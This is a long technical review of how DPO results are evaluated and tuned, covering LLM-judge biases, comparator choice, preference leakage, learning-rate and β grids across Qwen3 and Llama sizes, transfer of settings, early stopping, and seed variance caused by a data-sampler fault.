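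Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, present software that runs AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and two other benchmarks with any judge. They want to reduce the dependence on closed models, which can change without notice or disappear, as GPT-4o is doing. By default, their judge gives each answer a score s from 0 to 10, and the software turns the difference into a probability:

P(model preferred) = σ( 0.3 × (s_model − s_comparator) )

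A model that scores one point higher than the comparator on every prompt gets a win rate of 57 per cent. If the judge only chose the better answer, the same model would get 100 per cent. Win rates from the two formats are therefore not comparable, as Lushtaku and colleagues warn. The formula also does not adjust for answer length, so a DPO model still needs a separate length check.

Cohen's kappa measures the agreement between judges and people, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Seven general-purpose judges scored between 0.11 and 0.17 on answers from 20 strong models. The researchers reached only about 0.2 when they labelled 200 prompts themselves. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the difficulty of the task. A single verdict is weak evidence, and a win rate is informative only because it averages many verdicts.

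Changing the judge prompt made almost no difference to kappa. With the same judge model, the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard prompts gave values within 0.01 of that from Lushtaku and colleagues' own prompt. But a prompt can favour one kind of answer without changing overall agreement much. In Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation test, asking the judge to consider concision raised DPO's win rate. A prompt that does not mention length can therefore also understate a DPO result if the competing model writes longer answers.

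Changing the judge model can matter more. In a small test by Dubois and colleagues, Mistral Large's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 28.2 per cent with Claude 3 Opus as the judge, 32.7 with GPT-4 Turbo and 45.5 with Mistral Large itself. All three judges ranked the five models tested in the same order, but those models differed far more than two DPO configurations usually do.

### The comparator

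The same improvement raises the win rate more when the comparator is close to the model in strength. If a DPO model beats its starting model 60 per cent of the time, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that its odds of beating any comparator are 1.5 times the starting model's. The win rate would then rise from 50 to 60 per cent against a comparator as good as the starting model, but only from 5 to 7.3 per cent against one that beats the starting model 95 per cent of the time.

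Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried 22 comparators on Arena-Hard v2.0. The strongest, o3, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts were of little use for comparing the other models. The ranking obtained with o3 had a Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, of 0.82 with the ranking from all possible pairs of models. The figure was 0.96 for Gemma 3 27B, a model of middling strength. Across the comparators, the correlation with the human ranking ranged from 0.32 for o3 to 0.58 for the best.

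Win rates against a third model can also mislead because judges are not fully consistent. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo won half of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and that GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68 per cent of the time. GPT-4 Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68 per cent of the time, but it won 72 per cent. Many reported DPO gains are no larger than this four-point difference.

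Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing models directly when there are three or fewer or when a natural baseline exists. For DPO, that baseline is the starting model. A direct comparison avoids both problems, but it makes length control more important because the starting model usually writes shorter answers than the trained one.

### Response order and ties

Some judges favour the answer shown first, or the one shown second. Suppose that a DPO model and the model it is compared with are equally good, and that the judge picks the first answer in 20 per cent of comparisons regardless of quality. If the DPO model's answer is always shown first, it will win 0.8 × 50 + 20 = 60 per cent of comparisons. Randomising the order or judging every pair in both orders removes this advantage, but the verdicts based on position still pull the result towards an even split, so a true win rate of 60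 per cent is measured as 0.8 × 60 + 10 = 58 per cent.

The effect of answer order depends on the judge. Xu and colleagues examined prompts on which a judge compared three models in pairs. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, swapping the order of the answers reversed at least one of the three preferences on more than 96 per cent of prompts. GPT-4 Turbo was much more consistent. Judging both orders instead of a random one reduced GPT-4 Turbo's contradictory preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, by 17 to 44 per cent, but did not help with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

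The win rate also depends on how ties are counted. If a DPO model wins 40 comparisons, loses 30 and ties 30, its win rate is 55 per cent when each tie counts as half a win, 57 per cent when ties are left out, and 40 per cent when only outright wins count. Leaving ties out always raises the win rate of the model that is ahead. In Xu and colleagues' tests, allowing the judge to declare ties increased both position bias and contradictory preferences. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but made contradictions more frequent.

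### Sampling temperature and token limits

DPO changes the probabilities of answers, and the sampling temperature determines how much of that change appears in the answers the judge compares. Suppose a prompt has two possible one-token answers, and DPO raises the probability of the better one from 0.6 to 0.9. At temperature 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, the model gives the better answer 30 percentage points more often. At temperature 0, where the model always gives its most likely answer, nothing changes. But if DPO raises the probability from 0.45 to 0.55, the gain is 10 points at temperature 1 and 100 at temperature 0. A low temperature can therefore hide or exaggerate a gain, and a fair comparison uses the same temperature for both models.

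Gains from generating several answers and keeping the best can also be mistaken for an effect of training. On the 2024 AlpacaEval leaderboard, the version of Samba-CoE that chose the best of 16 answers had a raw win rate of 27.0 per cent, compared with 21.8 per cent for the standard version. The length-controlled rates were 31.5 and 27.6 per cent, respectively. The Snorkel model's score also came from choosing the best of 16 answers, so DPO was not its only advantage.

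A token limit on answers usually lowers DPO's measured gain, because longer answers reach the limit more often and a judge may mark down an answer that breaks off. A limit on how much text the judge receives has a similar effect. Lushtaku and colleagues advise caution with their EuroLLM results because the models' 4,096-token limit forced the team to cut several inputs. Truncation can also distort the length correction, as the test with shortened GPT-4 answers showed, so the share of answers that reach the limit is worth reporting.

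### Judges related to the labeller

When the same model labels the training pairs and judges the results, DPO may teach the trained model that judge's specific preferences. In Tunstall and colleagues' Zephyr experiments, GPT-4 had labelled the UltraFeedback pairs and also judged the trained models. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured the bias that this kind of overlap causes.

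In one study, researchers trained two copies of a model, each on data from a different large model, and had both large models judge the copies against each other. For each judge, they took its win rate for the copy trained on its own data and calculated the percentage by which this exceeded the average of both judges' win rates for that copy. The leakage score is the average of these two percentages. If each judge gives its own copy a win rate of 55 per cent and the other judge gives that copy 45 per cent, the score is (55 − 50) / 50 = 10 per cent.

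Before DPO, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on human-written responses. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash then each labelled pairs of responses to UltraFeedback prompts. After DPO, the leakage score was 7.7 per cent on Arena-Hard and 2.7 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, an average of 5.2 per cent. When win rates are near 50 per cent, this average means that a judge gives the model trained on its own labels a win rate about 5 points higher than the other judge does. The score was 23.6 per cent after SFT on responses written by the two large models.

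The judges wrote the training responses in the SFT experiment but only chose between responses in the DPO experiment, so this comparison does not show that DPO itself protects against leakage. DPO could cause more leakage if the judge also wrote the chosen responses.

Other results come from SFT alone, but they suggest when leakage may be a concern. Leakage fell to 8.9 per cent when the judge was a different model from the same series as the data generator, and to 2.8 per cent when it came from an older series. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no leakage towards each other's Mistral copies. The smallest models in three families (1 to 3 billion parameters) had the highest leakage scores, possibly because small models mostly pick up surface features such as formatting. For one pair of judges, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut leakage from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent.

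In a separate test on human-labelled comparisons, adjusting the judge's scores with held-out data reduced the bias, but changing the judge prompt did not. Choosing a judge from a different model family than the labeller is simpler. Mathematical questions showed the least leakage, so a fixed-answer benchmark is also a useful check, though only on the skills it covers.

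## A grid of learning rates, β values, model sizes and datasets

Most of the experiments so far changed one setting and held the rest fixed. Mahadik and colleagues varied the learning rate and β together, repeated the grid on models of different sizes, and then changed the dataset. Their experiments test two common shortcuts: tuning DPO on a small model before training a large one, and copying settings from another project.

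### The experiment

The grid covered five Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion. Each model received two epochs of SFT on about 1.9 million examples, then one epoch of DPO on 258,622 pairs at batch size 128. Both datasets are part of Dolci-Instruct, a collection built for the Olmo 3 models.

Every model had nine DPO runs, one for each combination of learning rate (1, 2 or 4 × 10⁻⁶) and β (0.01, 0.02 or 0.04). Each Qwen3 model also had one to nine runs with other combinations, plus nine runs on UltraFeedback. The 142 runs took 8,454 H100 GPU-hours and their evaluation took 3,395, a total of 11,849.

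Seven of the eleven benchmarks have fixed answers, including GSM8K, IFEval and TruthfulQA. The other four are chat benchmarks that use an LLM judge: Arena-Hard v2.0, MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and an Elo rating simulated with software by Lushtaku and colleagues. Two judges, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 4 31B, scored the same answers separately.

To combine benchmarks with different scales, Mahadik and colleagues standardised the scores on each one. They subtracted the mean score of all configurations at that model size, divided by the standard deviation, and averaged the results across benchmarks. A configuration that is one standard deviation above the mean on one benchmark and half a standard deviation below it on another averages 0.25 across the two. This gives every benchmark the same weight, even one on which the configurations differ only by chance. GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science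 questions, has only 198 items, so a score near 30 per cent has a standard error of about three points.

At 4 billion parameters, the best of 16 configurations scored about 295 Elo points above the worst. DPO's gain over the SFT model was only 176 points, so bad settings can be worse than no DPO. The full range may be wider, because the comparison leaves out two runs with lower learning rates, one of which had the best average chat score at this size.

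Chance in the choice of prompts cannot explain gaps of 295 and 176 points. When Lushtaku and colleagues rated eight open models from 1,000 comparisons each, most ratings had a 95 per cent interval of about 35 to 45 points either way. If their errors are independent, the difference between two such ratings is uncertain by roughly 55 points. Many neighbouring configurations probably differ by less than that.

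### Validation loss as a selection signal

Choosing the configuration with the lowest loss on held-out pairs takes the least compute, but in Mahadik and colleagues' grids it gave a normalised regret of 0.50 to 0.62. If scores are spread evenly between the best and the worst, a random choice has an expected regret of 0.5, so validation loss did no better than chance.

Losses at different values of β are on different scales, which could explain the whole problem, so Mahadik and colleagues also ranked the learning rates separately within each β. The table shows the rank correlation between each signal and the average score on all eleven benchmarks, with the sign of the loss reversed so that a positive number means a useful signal.

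| Qwen3 size | Validation loss, all configurations | Validation loss, within each β | Training accuracy, within each β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −0.48 | −0.67 | 0.95 |
| 1.7B | 0.37 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 4B | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 8B | 0.12 | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| 14B | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.11 |

Holding β fixed made the loss much more useful at 14B but less useful at 0.6B. Accuracy on the training pairs ranked the learning rates almost perfectly for the two smallest models but failed for the larger ones. This is probably because higher learning rates fit the training pairs better, and the small models happened to do best at high learning rates.

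The loss results may partly measure memorisation, because the training data may have included the 1,300 validation pairs. The runs ended at about step 2,031, which is the length of one epoch over the complete dataset of 259,922 pairs at batch size 128. Without the validation pairs, an epoch takes only about 2,021 steps. Mahadik and colleagues do not explain the difference.

Validation loss did somewhat better in a separate search by the same team. For each Qwen3 model, an algorithm proposed 20 configurations in sequence to find the lowest validation loss. The configuration with the lowest loss had a mean regret of 0.16 on the fixed-answer benchmarks and 0.39 on the chat benchmarks. At 4B, it ranked first of 19 on the fixed-answer benchmarks and sixteenth on chat. These regrets are not comparable with those from the grids, because the search started from differently trained SFT models and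 covered a wider range of settings. A range that includes very bad configurations makes the regret of all the others smaller.

### Agreement between benchmarks and between judges

If validation loss is a poor guide, a team has to choose a configuration by downstream scores, and its choice depends on which benchmarks it uses. For the Qwen3 models trained with Dolci, every pair of chat benchmarks ranked the configurations in a broadly similar order at every model size, while pairs of fixed-answer benchmarks ranged from strong agreement to strong disagreement at the same size. After training on UltraFeedback, the average correlation ranged, depending on model size, from 0.39 to 0.62 between chat benchmarks and from −0.01 to 0.53 between fixed-answer benchmarks.

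Mahadik and colleagues attribute the disagreement among fixed-answer benchmarks to real conflicts between skills, but noise can explain some of it. Correlations between unrelated rankings of nine configurations average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.35. The 0.6B model's fixed-answer correlations on UltraFeedback are similar, averaging 0.09 with a standard deviation of 0.35. The standard deviation was 0.57 at 14B and 0.57 to 0.66 on the Llama models, which is more than chance would usually produce. For those models, some settings that improve one skill probably harm another.

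The same judge scored all four chat benchmarks, so any bias it has would affect all four rankings and make their agreement weaker evidence of quality. Comparing its rankings with those of a second judge partly tests for this bias. For models of 1.7B and above, the two judges' combined chat rankings had correlations of 0.90 to 0.98. They agreed less on single benchmarks, with correlations of 0.45 for MT-Bench at 14B and 0.57 for Elo at 8B, so averaging several benchmarks made the choice of judge less important. The comparison would not reveal a bias that both judges could share, such as a preference for longer answers.

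At 0.6B, the correlation between the judges' combined rankings was −0.27, and for Elo alone it was −0.73. Mahadik and colleagues suggest that answers from such a small model may differ too little for judges to rank them consistently. A correlation of −0.27 from nine configurations is compatible with no relationship, so it is better evidence of inconsistent rankings than of opposite preferences.

AlpacaEval 2 was an exception on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where its ranking of configurations correlated negatively with those of the other three chat benchmarks. Those three correlated with one another at 0.87 to 0.95. The team tentatively attributes this to AlpacaEval's judge, which outputs a single token and gives no reasons. But AlpacaEval's score was also the only one of the four that controlled for length, which would lower the rank of any configurations that had won on the other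 benchmarks by writing longer answers. Reporting the average answer length for each configuration would help separate these explanations.

### The best settings at each size

The table shows the best configuration found for each model on Dolci. Learning rates are in millionths (10⁻⁶), and each is followed by β.

| Model | All eleven benchmarks | Chat | Fixed-answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 4, 0.01 | 8, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 |
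| Qwen3 1.7B | 8, 0.01 | 4, 0.02 | 8, 0.01 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2, 0.01 | 0.4, 0.01 | 2, 0.01 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1, 0.01 | 0.4, 0.01 | 4, 0.01 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.4, 0.01 | 0.4, 0.01 | 4, 0.02 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2, 0.01 | 4, 0.01 | 2, 0.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4, 0.01 | 2, 0.01 | 4, 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4, 0.02 | 1, 0.02 | 4, 0.02 |

The best overall learning rate for Qwen3 fell by a factor of 20 as model size increased from 1.7B to 14B. The three Llama models show no such decline, though the largest comes from a different release. The choice of evaluation mattered about as much as model size. For Qwen3 8B, the best learning rate for fixed-answer benchmarks was ten times the best one for chat.

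Most of these are the best values tested rather than true optima. Only one of the 24 winners, the chat winner at 1.7B, lies inside the tested range for both learning rate and β, and even then no run combined β = 0.02 with a higher learning rate. At 14B, lower learning rates did worse than the overall winner's, but its β of 0.01 is again the lowest tested. In the search guided by validation loss, all five selected learning rates were above the main grid's highest rate for the same model size. The selected configurations at 4B and 14B were the best in their search on fixed-answer benchmarks, so the main grid's learning rates may stop too low for those benchmarks.

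A β of 0.01 is a tenth of the default that Rafailov and colleagues chose in 2023, but the team that made the Dolci data used a similar strength. According to *Olmo 3*, they trained the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model for one epoch at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, with β set to 5 and log-ratios divided by length, as in Geng and colleagues' runs. For a 500-token response, this is equivalent to a β of 0.01 without length division. At that length, the learning rate and β match the best overall settings for Qwen3 8B, although the two models come from different families.

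The grid also shows why β and the learning rate need tuning together. At 8B, a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ had a regret of 0.29 with β = 0.01 and 1.00 with β = 0.04, so a test at the larger β alone would have made this learning rate look useless. A search that changes one setting at a time can get stuck in such a landscape. Suppose four configurations have these scores:

| | β = 0.01 | β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
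| Learning rate 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 10 | 6 |
| Learning rate 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 | 8 |

A team that starts with β = 0.04 will pick the higher learning rate, because its result is better (8 against 6). It then compares the two values of β at that learning rate and keeps 0.04 (8 against 3). It never tests the other β at the lower learning rate, which is the best configuration.

With three values of each, tuning the learning rate and β one after the other takes five runs instead of the nine in a full grid. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) did this for paraphrase detection, comparing learning rates at β = 0.2 and then values of β at the best learning rate. Both steps showed only modest differences. The chosen and rejected responses in that task were the correct and incorrect labels, which leaves the model little room to go wrong in other ways, so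 these results don't show that separate tuning is safe for open-ended chat.

### Reusing settings on a larger model

*Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes tuning on a small model to save time and energy. The developers tried 24 combinations on Qwen3 0.6B, checked the best two on an 8B model, and used the winner for all their final runs, including one at 14B. They also selected checkpoints by validation loss. Mahadik and colleagues' study gives reasons to doubt both choices, although it used a different language and different data.

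On the chat benchmarks, the nine shared configurations ranked similarly for Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B, with a correlation of 0.70. Rankings were also similar across the 4B, 8B and 14B models, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.82. Configurations that worked better for the two small models tended to work worse for the three large ones, and all six correlations between the groups were negative, from −0.72 to −0.13.

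Unrelated rankings of nine items produce a correlation beyond ±0.7 about one time in twenty, so most of the six values are weak evidence on their own. They also aren't independent, because all six come from the same five rankings. The reversal still appears when all eleven benchmarks are included, with correlations of −0.78 to −0.25 between the groups. But the agreement among the larger models mostly disappears. The 4B model's ranking correlated at 0.67 with the 8B model's but only 0.23 with the 14B model's, and the 8B and 14B rankings were unrelated (−0.02).

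Settings that work best on small models can do very badly on a larger one. Among the nine shared configurations, both small models did best overall with a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.01. The same configuration had a regret of 0.997 at 4B, where it was practically the worst of the nine, but only 0.287 at 8B. The best configuration at 4B had the same β and half the learning rate, so doubling the learning rate took the 4B model from the best result to practically the worst. Training at 4B may have a sharp upper limit on the learning rate, or this run may have gone badly by chance. One seed per configuration is not enough to tell which.

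Mahadik and colleagues conclude that the difference in size between two models does not predict whether settings will transfer. They point out that moving settings from the 0.6B model to the 8B model reduced performance less than moving them from 1.7B to 4B. But the same configuration had been selected for both small models, so this comparison only shows that it reduced performance more at 4B than at 8B.

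The appendix contains another inconsistency. One table gives the same shared winner for 8B and 14B, so transferring either model's choice to 4B should produce the same regret, but the reported regrets are 0.028 and 0.251. The winner at one of these sizes must have changed between the two analyses, perhaps because the team standardised the scores over different sets of configurations. Either way, the top configurations at these sizes probably have similar scores.

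The training software may also have contributed to the reversal, because it changed at the same point as the rankings, between 1.7B and 4B. Mahadik and colleagues trained the 0.6B and 1.7B models with distributed data parallelism (DDP), in which every GPU holds a full copy of the model. They trained the 4B, 8B and 14B models with ZeRO-3, which splits the weights and the optimiser state across GPUs.

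The software could affect the results through numerical precision. All the runs used bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so adding 0.000001 to a weight of that size changes nothing after rounding. A learning rate of 10⁻⁶ typically produces updates of about 0.000001, so only weights within roughly 0.0005 of zero would change. Training programs can avoid this by applying the updates to a 32-bit master copy of the weights.

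Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, found that the best learning rate was lower with a 32-bit master copy than without one, especially for DPO. For SFT on a 6.7-billion-parameter coding model, their method chose 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ with the copy and 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ without it, a factor of eight. A difference that large could explain much of the gap between the small and large Qwen3 models, but Mahadik and colleagues don't say whether both of their setups kept such a copy.

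Their other runs offer a rough test of this explanation:

- Qwen3 0.6B and Llama 1B both used DDP, and their rankings agreed (0.67).
- Qwen3 4B used ZeRO-3 and Llama 3B used DDP, and their rankings disagreed (−0.67).
- Qwen3 8B and Llama 8B both used ZeRO-3, yet their rankings also disagreed (−0.40).

The first two comparisons fit the explanation, but the third does not. On UltraFeedback, the 8B and 14B models did best at the highest learning rate even with ZeRO-3, so ZeRO-3 alone does not make low rates work better for large models. Training the 1.7B model with ZeRO-3 on Dolci would take little compute and would show how much ZeRO-3 matters.

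Models of similar size can also need different settings. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) reports selected DPO learning rates of 1 × 10⁻⁷ for Mistral 7B and 3 × 10⁻⁷ for both Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 7B.

Chen and colleagues propose tuning on part of the target model instead of on a smaller one. They train only the last of the transformer's stacked blocks at several learning rates. They then divide the best rate by the number of blocks if training keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights, or by the square root of that number if it does not. For a model with 32 blocks, the divisor is 32 or about 5.7. Trying five learning rates this way on the coding model took about half the GPU time of one full run. But they mainly judged learning rates by training loss, and they kept β fixed for DPO, so a team would still need to compare the answers from a few full runs.

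### Reusing settings on another dataset

To test the second shortcut, Mahadik and colleagues repeated the nine shared configurations on UltraFeedback, starting from the same SFT models. They then measured the regret across all eleven benchmarks from using the best configuration for one dataset to train on the other.

| Qwen3 size | Dolci winner | UltraFeedback winner | Regret, Dolci to UltraFeedback | Regret, UltraFeedback to Dolci |
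|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4, 0.01 | 4, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 2, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 1, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the 8B and 14B models, the best of the nine configurations on each dataset was the worst on the other. Mahadik and colleagues take this as evidence that DPO settings depend on the preference data. But the number of training steps also differed between the datasets. UltraFeedback supplied 60,000 training pairs, so its runs lasted about 469 steps, compared with 2,031 for Dolci.

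A shorter run usually needs a higher learning rate. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) reports that in pretraining at a fixed batch size, the best learning rate falls with the square root of the number of steps. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) reports a weaker relationship, close to the cube root. The Dolci runs had 4.33 times as many steps as the UltraFeedback runs. Under these rules, the difference in length alone would make the best learning rate on UltraFeedback 1.6 to 2.1 times the best rate on Dolci.

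At 4B, the best learning rate was twice as high on UltraFeedback as on Dolci. The difference in training length could fully explain this. At 8B and 14B it was four times as high, or possibly more, since 4 × 10⁻⁶ was the highest rate tested. The rules from pretraining do not explain a difference that large, and they may not apply to DPO at all. Training length could still explain it if what matters is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. With the linear schedule used here, the average learning rate is about half the peak, so the sum is proportional to the peak multiplied by the number of steps. In units of 10⁻⁶, that product is 1 × 2,031 = 2,031 for the best Dolci run and 4 × 469 = 1,876 for the best UltraFeedback run, a difference of 8 per cent.

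Training length does not explain the change in β as easily, and something else was probably involved. If the shorter runs needed more movement per step, their best β should have been the same or smaller, because a larger β normally keeps the model closer to the reference model. But the best runs on UltraFeedback had a larger β. On Dolci at 8B, a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ also did much worse with β = 0.04 than with β = 0.01, although the risk of moving too far should have been greater at 0.01.

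Response length is one possible explanation. The same change in log-probability per token produces a larger margin on longer responses, and a smaller β compensates for this. Mahadik and colleagues allowed up to 4,096 tokens for a prompt and response together on Dolci and 2,048 on UltraFeedback, and their software truncated responses that didn't fit. They don't report how long the responses were or how many were truncated. For the 4B model, they also used different training software for each dataset, ZeRO-3 for Dolci and DDP for UltraFeedback.

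One could separate the effect of the data from that of training length by running the nine configurations on a random 60,000 Dolci pairs, with the learning rate falling to zero by step 469. If the best settings then matched those found on UltraFeedback, length would be the main cause of the difference, whereas if they did not change, the cause would be the data or the sequence limits. Judging by the original runs, this control would take about 220 GPU-hours at 8B, less than 2 per cent of the study's total. Because it would cover only one pair of datasets, even a clear result would not show how often settings fail to transfer between others.

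Copying settings from a run with different data and a different length may be as bad as choosing the worst configuration in the grid. *Olmo 3* avoided this problem by varying the learning rate and the number of pairs together. It found that performance rose to an optimum that depended on the task, then fell with further training.

### Partial runs as a guide

A team that cannot rely on results from another model or dataset can start several runs on its own model and data and stop the unpromising ones early. To test this, Mahadik and colleagues compared the ranking of configurations at about 30 per cent of training with their final ranking. They took the early ranking at step 600 for Dolci, using all eleven benchmarks, and at step 144 for UltraFeedback, for which the figures below cover the chat benchmarks.

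| Qwen3 size | Rank correlation on Dolci | Rank correlation on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1.7B | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 4B | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 8B | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| 14B | 0.63 | 0.65 |

At 4B on Dolci, the configuration that scored highest at step 600 also finished best, whereas at 1.7B the configuration leading at that step finished worst. Early rankings were less reliable for the larger models, and their reliability did not improve steadily during training. On UltraFeedback, the correlation for the 1.7B model was only 0.08 at step 96 but had recovered by step 144. For two of the three Llama models, the configuration leading at 20 per cent of training was the eventual winner. For Llama 1B, the eventual winner first took the lead at step 1,400.

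The intermediate and final scores in these comparisons come from the same run, so the same random seed affects both. This does not matter to a team that continues its best partial runs. If the team restarts the chosen configuration with another seed, the early ranking will probably predict the final results less well than it does in the table.

A checkpoint from step 600 of a long run is also different from the result of a 600-step run, because the learning rate follows another path. In the Dolci runs it rose for the first 203 steps, then fell in a straight line to zero at step 2,031. At step 600 it was still at

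(2,031 − 600) / (2,031 − 203) = 78 per cent of its peak.

In a run planned for 600 steps, the learning rate would have reached zero by step 600. Summed over the first 600 steps, the learning rate comes to 455 times its peak in the longer run and 300 times its peak in the shorter one. By this measure, the longer run's checkpoint at step 600 has had about one and a half times as much training.

A checkpoint from the middle of a run has also missed the final phase, in which small updates let the weights settle. At a high learning rate, the weights keep moving around a good solution, and a model can score worse than it would after a few hundred smaller steps. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) makes the same point about cosine decay, another schedule with a fixed end, and adds that some training methods lead while the learning rate is high and others gain more when it falls. A mid-run ranking can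 therefore change for reasons unrelated to the amount of data.

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes how a family of Japanese and English models was pretrained to give checkpoints that could be compared fairly. The developers kept the learning rate constant during the main run. Whenever they wanted a finished model, they copied the current state and lowered the learning rate to zero on the copy alone. A DPO team could do the same to learn how its results depend on the number of steps, without a separate full run for each length.

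Some evidence suggests that rankings usually stay the same after the final learning-rate decay. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) reports a pretraining test on a 100-million-parameter model that compared several lengths of warm-up, the initial period of rising learning rates. The rankings before and after the decay were mostly the same, with changes mainly at higher peak learning rates. The test used one seed and compared warm-up lengths, so it gives only indirect support for ranking DPO learning rates early.

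For these reasons, Mahadik and colleagues' partial runs help in deciding which long run to continue, but they are a poor way to choose settings for a small dataset. With 5,000 pairs and a batch size of 128, an epoch is only about 39 steps. At step 39 of a Dolci run, the learning rate had barely begun to rise, so the settings in the lead at that point are weak evidence of what would suit the smaller dataset.

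The partial results also don't show whether training went on too long. The appendix plots rankings and regret at each checkpoint but not the scores themselves, so readers can't tell from it whether quality peaked before the end, as it did in Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation runs. The correlation with the final ranking could be high whether every configuration improved to the last step or all of them declined after step 600. Mahadik and colleagues have released the benchmark scores for every checkpoint, so anyone can check this without training a model.

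Partial runs reduce the training for nine configurations to the equivalent of 4.8 full runs. Training all nine to step 600 takes 5,400 steps, and continuing the best three to the end takes another 4,293. Keeping three protects against the changes in ranking seen among the larger models. The extra evaluations offset some of the reduction in GPU time, since evaluation accounted for 29 per cent of GPU time in the study.

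Algorithms can also decide which configurations to try and when to stop each run. Mahadik and colleagues simulated four of these algorithms on surfaces fitted to their Qwen3 results and compared them with random search. With enough computing time for about 16 full runs, only conformalised quantile regression reliably beat random search on all four kinds of fitted surface. This method predicts the score of an untested configuration and how uncertain that prediction is. Its standardised chat score was 0.08 to 0.16 higher than that of random search, which reached about 1. With time for only two full runs, no algorithm did detectably better than random search, because time ran out before the runs had produced enough results to guide the algorithms' choices.

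## How much results change between seeds, model sizes and scoring rules

Li (2026) repeated many runs with different seeds in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, whereas Mahadik and colleagues trained each configuration once. This single-author preprint covers about 240 runs of DPO and competing methods on Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The preference pairs came from the models' own answers to GSM8K training problems. The main score is the share of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems that a model solves with greedy decoding.

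### The spread of DPO scores

At 1.5 billion parameters, DPO scored 49.58, 49.43 and 48.22 per cent with three seeds, an average of 49.08 with a standard deviation of 0.61 points. At 3 billion, it scored 16.45 and 12.43 per cent with two seeds, a standard deviation of 2.01 points. Li suggests that training may become less stable as models grow.

Both figures are population standard deviations, which describe only the runs that took place. Estimating how much further runs would vary requires the sample standard deviation, which divides by n − 1 instead of the number of runs, n:

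s = √( Σ (score − mean)² / (n − 1) )

The estimated spread between seeds is 0.75 points at 1.5B and 2.84 at 3B, but these estimates are very uncertain. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true spread runs from 0.4 to 4.7 points at 1.5B and from 1.3 to 91 points at 3B, where two seeds put practically no upper limit on the spread.

A separate experiment at 1.5B also weakens the case that instability grows with model size. With five seeds, DPO averaged 49.76 per cent with a sample standard deviation of 2.27, close to the 3B figure. This is three times the spread from three seeds, but chance could explain the difference. If the true spreads were equal, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur about one time in ten. A software fault is another reason to doubt the 2.27.

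### The data-sampler fault

PyTorch's DistributedSampler shuffles the training examples and divides them among GPUs. Its seed is separate from the training run's seed. In OpenMMLab's version (*Source code for mmdet.datasets.samplers.distributed_sampler*), the order of the examples depends only on the epoch number plus the sampler's seed, which is 0 by default.

Li's software never passed the training seed to the sampler, so every run used the same examples in the same order. Full fine-tuning starts from existing weights, and the calculations were deterministic, so runs with different seeds produced identical models. DPO at 1.5B scored exactly 51.18 per cent with all three seeds, and five of six methods at 0.5B showed no variation between seeds.

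Li suspects that the fault affects other distributed training studies, but it is not universal. Hugging Face's training software uses the training seed for data sampling unless the user sets another, according to the Hugging Face forum thread *Set_seed and training argument's data_seed*.

After correcting the fault, Li retrained a 1.5B-parameter model with each of five methods. KTO trains on separate good and bad responses instead of pairs. SimPO drops the reference model and divides log-probabilities by response length. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

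| Method | Before the fix | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Seed 456 | Sample standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.66 | 53.90 | 55.19 | 53.98 | 0.72 |
| IPO | 52.39 | 52.54 | 52.16 | 52.01 | 0.27 |
| KTO | 51.71 | 51.33 | 53.22 | 48.90 | 2.17 |
| DPO | 51.18 | 49.58 | 49.43 | 48.22 | 0.75 |
| SimPO | 43.44 | 36.85 | 38.06 | 41.09 | 2.18 |

The original DPO run, which used a fourth data order, beat all three reruns. Including it raises DPO's standard deviation from 0.75 to 1.22. The seed may also have determined which pairs a run used. Each epoch had 400 micro-batches, and the listed batch size implies one pair per micro-batch, so an epoch covered only 400 pairs. If the full dataset was larger, different shuffles selected different pairs.

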